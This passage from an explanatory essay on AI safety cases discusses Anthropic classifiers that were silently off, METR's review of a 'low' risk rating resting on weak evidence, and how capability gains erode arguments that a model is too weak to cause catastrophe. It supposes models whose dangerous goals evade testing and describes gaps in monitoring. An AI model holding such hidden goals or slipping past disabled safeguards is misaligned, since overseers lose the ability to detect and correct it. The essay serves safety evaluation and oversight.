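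Outsiders who read only a description of the classifiers could not have known that some were off. Anthropic could have found out sooner by regularly sending harmless test requests through every route into its models and checking that the classifiers responded. Mowshowitz credits the company with including problems in the report that it did not have to disclose. Readers who punish a company for such a disclosure give other companies a reason to keep quiet, but the disclosure also shows that the earlier, more reassuring rating was wrong.

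### When the conclusion is right and the evidence is weak

METR's May 2026 review of the case on automated research had also accepted Anthropic's conclusion but did not find its evidence adequate. One could argue that the inadequate evidence hardly matters, since the releases did not end in catastrophe and the reviewers agreed that they were unlikely to. A model too weak to cause a catastrophe is safe in that respect whatever its goals, so a company with good evidence that its model is that weak does not need equally good evidence that the model is aligned.

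But the argument that a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe becomes less reliable as models improve. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has dangerous goals that the company's tests have missed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance that a model with such goals could carry out a catastrophe. The overall risk is 1 in 10,000. If the next model is capable enough to raise the second figure to 1 in 20, the risk becomes 1 in 200, or fifty times as high, even though the evidence about the model's goals is as good as before. A company that had treated the earlier "low" risk as proof that its alignment tests worked would not expect this increase.

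Anthropic recognised this in 2025, when it wrote that its case for Opus 4 relied on the model's limited capabilities, its lack of consistent dangerous goals, its similarity to earlier models, and incomplete monitoring and security, and that the risk could rise substantially if any one became much weaker. At least two have since weakened. Mythos Preview was a bigger jump from its predecessor than earlier models had been, and METR could no longer find an upper limit for Mythos 5 with its hardest tasks.

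A run of correct conclusions can also make weak evidence seem good enough, as successful shuttle flights did with damaged O-rings. METR's acceptance of the "low" rating may add to this effect if people remember it but forget the reasons. In its 2025 review, METR had asked Anthropic to identify which evidence would have changed the conclusion if the results had been different. It also recommended predicting each model's performance in advance and developing tests that could set an upper limit on the abilities of models that can do tasks lasting tens or hundreds of hours. When its case relies on a model's weakness, Anthropic could name the test result at which it would stop using that argument, and have the stronger alignment evidence ready before a model reaches that result.
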